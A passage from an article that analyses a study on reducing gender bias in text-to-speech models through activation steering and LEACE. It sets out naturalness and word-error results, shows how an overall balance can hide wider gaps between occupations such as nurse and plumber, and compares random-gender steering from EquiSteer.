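| PromptTTS++ | 3.68 | 3.72 | 3.60 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| VoxInstruct | 2.29 | 2.28 | 2.29 | 31.8 | 27.8 | 29.5 |

Steering lowered the naturalness score by less than 0.1 in every model. The largest rise in word errors was 3.3 percentage points, in Parler-TTS Large. LEACE scored slightly better than steering on naturalness in every model except VoxInstruct, and on word errors in every model except Parler-TTS Mini. The median change in word errors under steering was zero, so a minority of recordings probably account for the differences in the averages.

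These measures don't show whether the voice still fits the rest of the description. A steered "gentle" voice could be clear but no longer sound gentle, because the difference between "man" and "woman" may carry other associations, such as roughness or authority. Chen and colleagues say they don't claim that *d* isolates gender.

There were no listening tests either. In earlier checks, the gender classifier's labels matched people's 95 to 98 per cent of the time, but those checks used uncorrected speech. Steering puts the generator in a state that may never have occurred in training, and the classifier could make new mistakes on the resulting speech. If it wrongly labelled even 5 per cent of the recordings as male, the true female share would be five points higher than reported, which is more than the remaining distance from parity in three of the models. Having a few people label 400 steered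 recordings, as Kuan and Lee did for ordinary ones, would resolve most of this uncertainty.

### Balanced totals and balanced occupations

In Parler-TTS Large, the total of 51.3 per cent comes from groups that lean in opposite directions.

| Parler-TTS Large | Number of prompts | Before (% female) | After (% female) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | 100 | 53.0 | 36.0 |
| Career | 2,600 | 88.5 | 71.8 |
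| Personality | 3,900 | 85.7 | 61.1 |
| Two kinds | 3,100 | 64.0 | 39.8 |
| Three kinds | 3,100 | 61.3 | 33.8 |
| All | 12,800 | 74.8 | 51.3 |

The total is balanced only for this mix of prompts. A user whose prompts named only careers would still hear women 72 per cent of the time. A user who always described status, career and personality together would hear men 66 per cent of the time, which is further from parity than before the correction.

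Differences between individual descriptions matter even more for stereotypes. Chen and colleagues calculated the female share for each descriptor (a single career, personality trait or level of status). After steering, the standard deviation of these shares rose from 13.9 to 17.8 percentage points in Parler-TTS Mini and from 18.1 to 25.5 in Parler-TTS Large. The ranking of the descriptors hardly changed, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.92 between the shares before and after steering. Random variation alone would have limited these correlations to about 0.95.

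Log-odds help to explain the wider spread. In the four large groups of prompts in Parler-TTS Large, steering lowered the log-odds of a female voice by similar amounts, between about 1.0 and 1.3. Suppose that it lowers them by 1.1 for every job, and apply this to the shares that Kuan and Lee measured in Large v1:

- "Nurse" goes from 99.4 to 98.2 per cent female.
- "Plumber" goes from 53.0 to 27.3 per cent female.

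In this example, the gap between the nurse and the plumber grows from 46 to 71 points. The nurse still nearly always has a woman's voice, while the plumber, who was close to parity, now usually has a man's. The model's general lean towards women had been hiding the stereotype, and steering moved the plumber away from that lean without strengthening the association in log-odds. A listener would hear a more stereotyped cast, even though the overall gender balance had improved.

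The wider spread doesn't cancel out all of the benefit. A descriptor's typical distance from parity depends on both the spread and the average:

distance² = spread² + (average − 50)²

Chen and colleagues don't publish the average across descriptors, but the group results allow a rough estimate. The typical distance from parity fell from about 31 to 18 points in Parler-TTS Mini and from about 38 to 28 in Parler-TTS Large. Most descriptors probably moved closer to parity, but the differences between them became easier to hear.

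The correction succeeded much more clearly with PromptTTS++. The model's spread fell from 32.6 to 10.6 points, and its typical distance from parity fell from about 38 to 11. Before the correction, this model gave electricians only men's voices and midwives only women's. The test presumably covered the same 69 descriptors as the earlier experiment in *The Binding Effect*, since the number of prompts in each group matches. With a spread of 10.6 points, at most three of the 69 could still have voices of only one gender, so the sharp split between men's and women's jobs must have largely disappeared.

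VoxInstruct's spread barely changed. Its careers had differed little to begin with, so there was less stereotyping to remove.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a single shift can widen the spread, and that Parler-TTS Large and VoxInstruct keep some of their imbalances. But they don't publish gender shares for individual careers after steering, so readers can't check directly whether the shares for nurses and plumbers moved closer together.

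### Steering towards a random gender

A fixed shift moves every prompt in the same direction, so it can't correct the bias for both nurses and plumbers. *EquiSteer* (Gaintseva, Achara and colleagues, 2026) instead steers image generators toward a gender chosen by coin flip for each image. It removes any existing gender signal from the model's internal activations, then adds the signal for the chosen gender at the strength that an explicit request would typically produce.

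They tested eight professions in Stable Diffusion 1.5, with 1,000 images of each. The average distance from parity fell from 40.3 to 5.1 points. The share of men among nurses rose from 0.7 to 43.2 per cent, and the share of women among technicians from 0.7 to 37.5 per cent. The procedure therefore moved the two professions in opposite directions, as a correction for stereotypes has to.

EquiSteer also replaces the word list with a check on the activations at the start of generation. If they already point towards one gender more strongly than a set threshold, it leaves the image alone. This could catch "actress" even if it isn't on a list. It could also treat the stereotype in "nurse" as an explicit request, but the results for nurses suggest that this didn't happen often. Without the check, the method frequently overrode prompts that asked for a man.

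No one appears to have tried this with speech, but the search for α suggests how a simple version would work. In PromptTTS++, an α of −1 made all 500 recordings female and an α of 1 made them all male. Choosing between the two values at random would therefore give each description in that set an equal chance of a male or female voice. Chen and colleagues rejected these values because a fixed shift that strong gives every voice the same gender, but a randomly chosen shift would rely on that effect. They don't report how natural or intelligible the speech was at these values.

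The same approach would fail in Parler-TTS Mini at the strengths tested. Even the strongest push towards men produced a man's voice less than half the time, so choosing at random between −2.5 and 2.5 would give a female share of 75 per cent, the average of 96.8 and 53.2. For Parler-TTS, writing "male" or "female" into the prompt is simpler and more effective.
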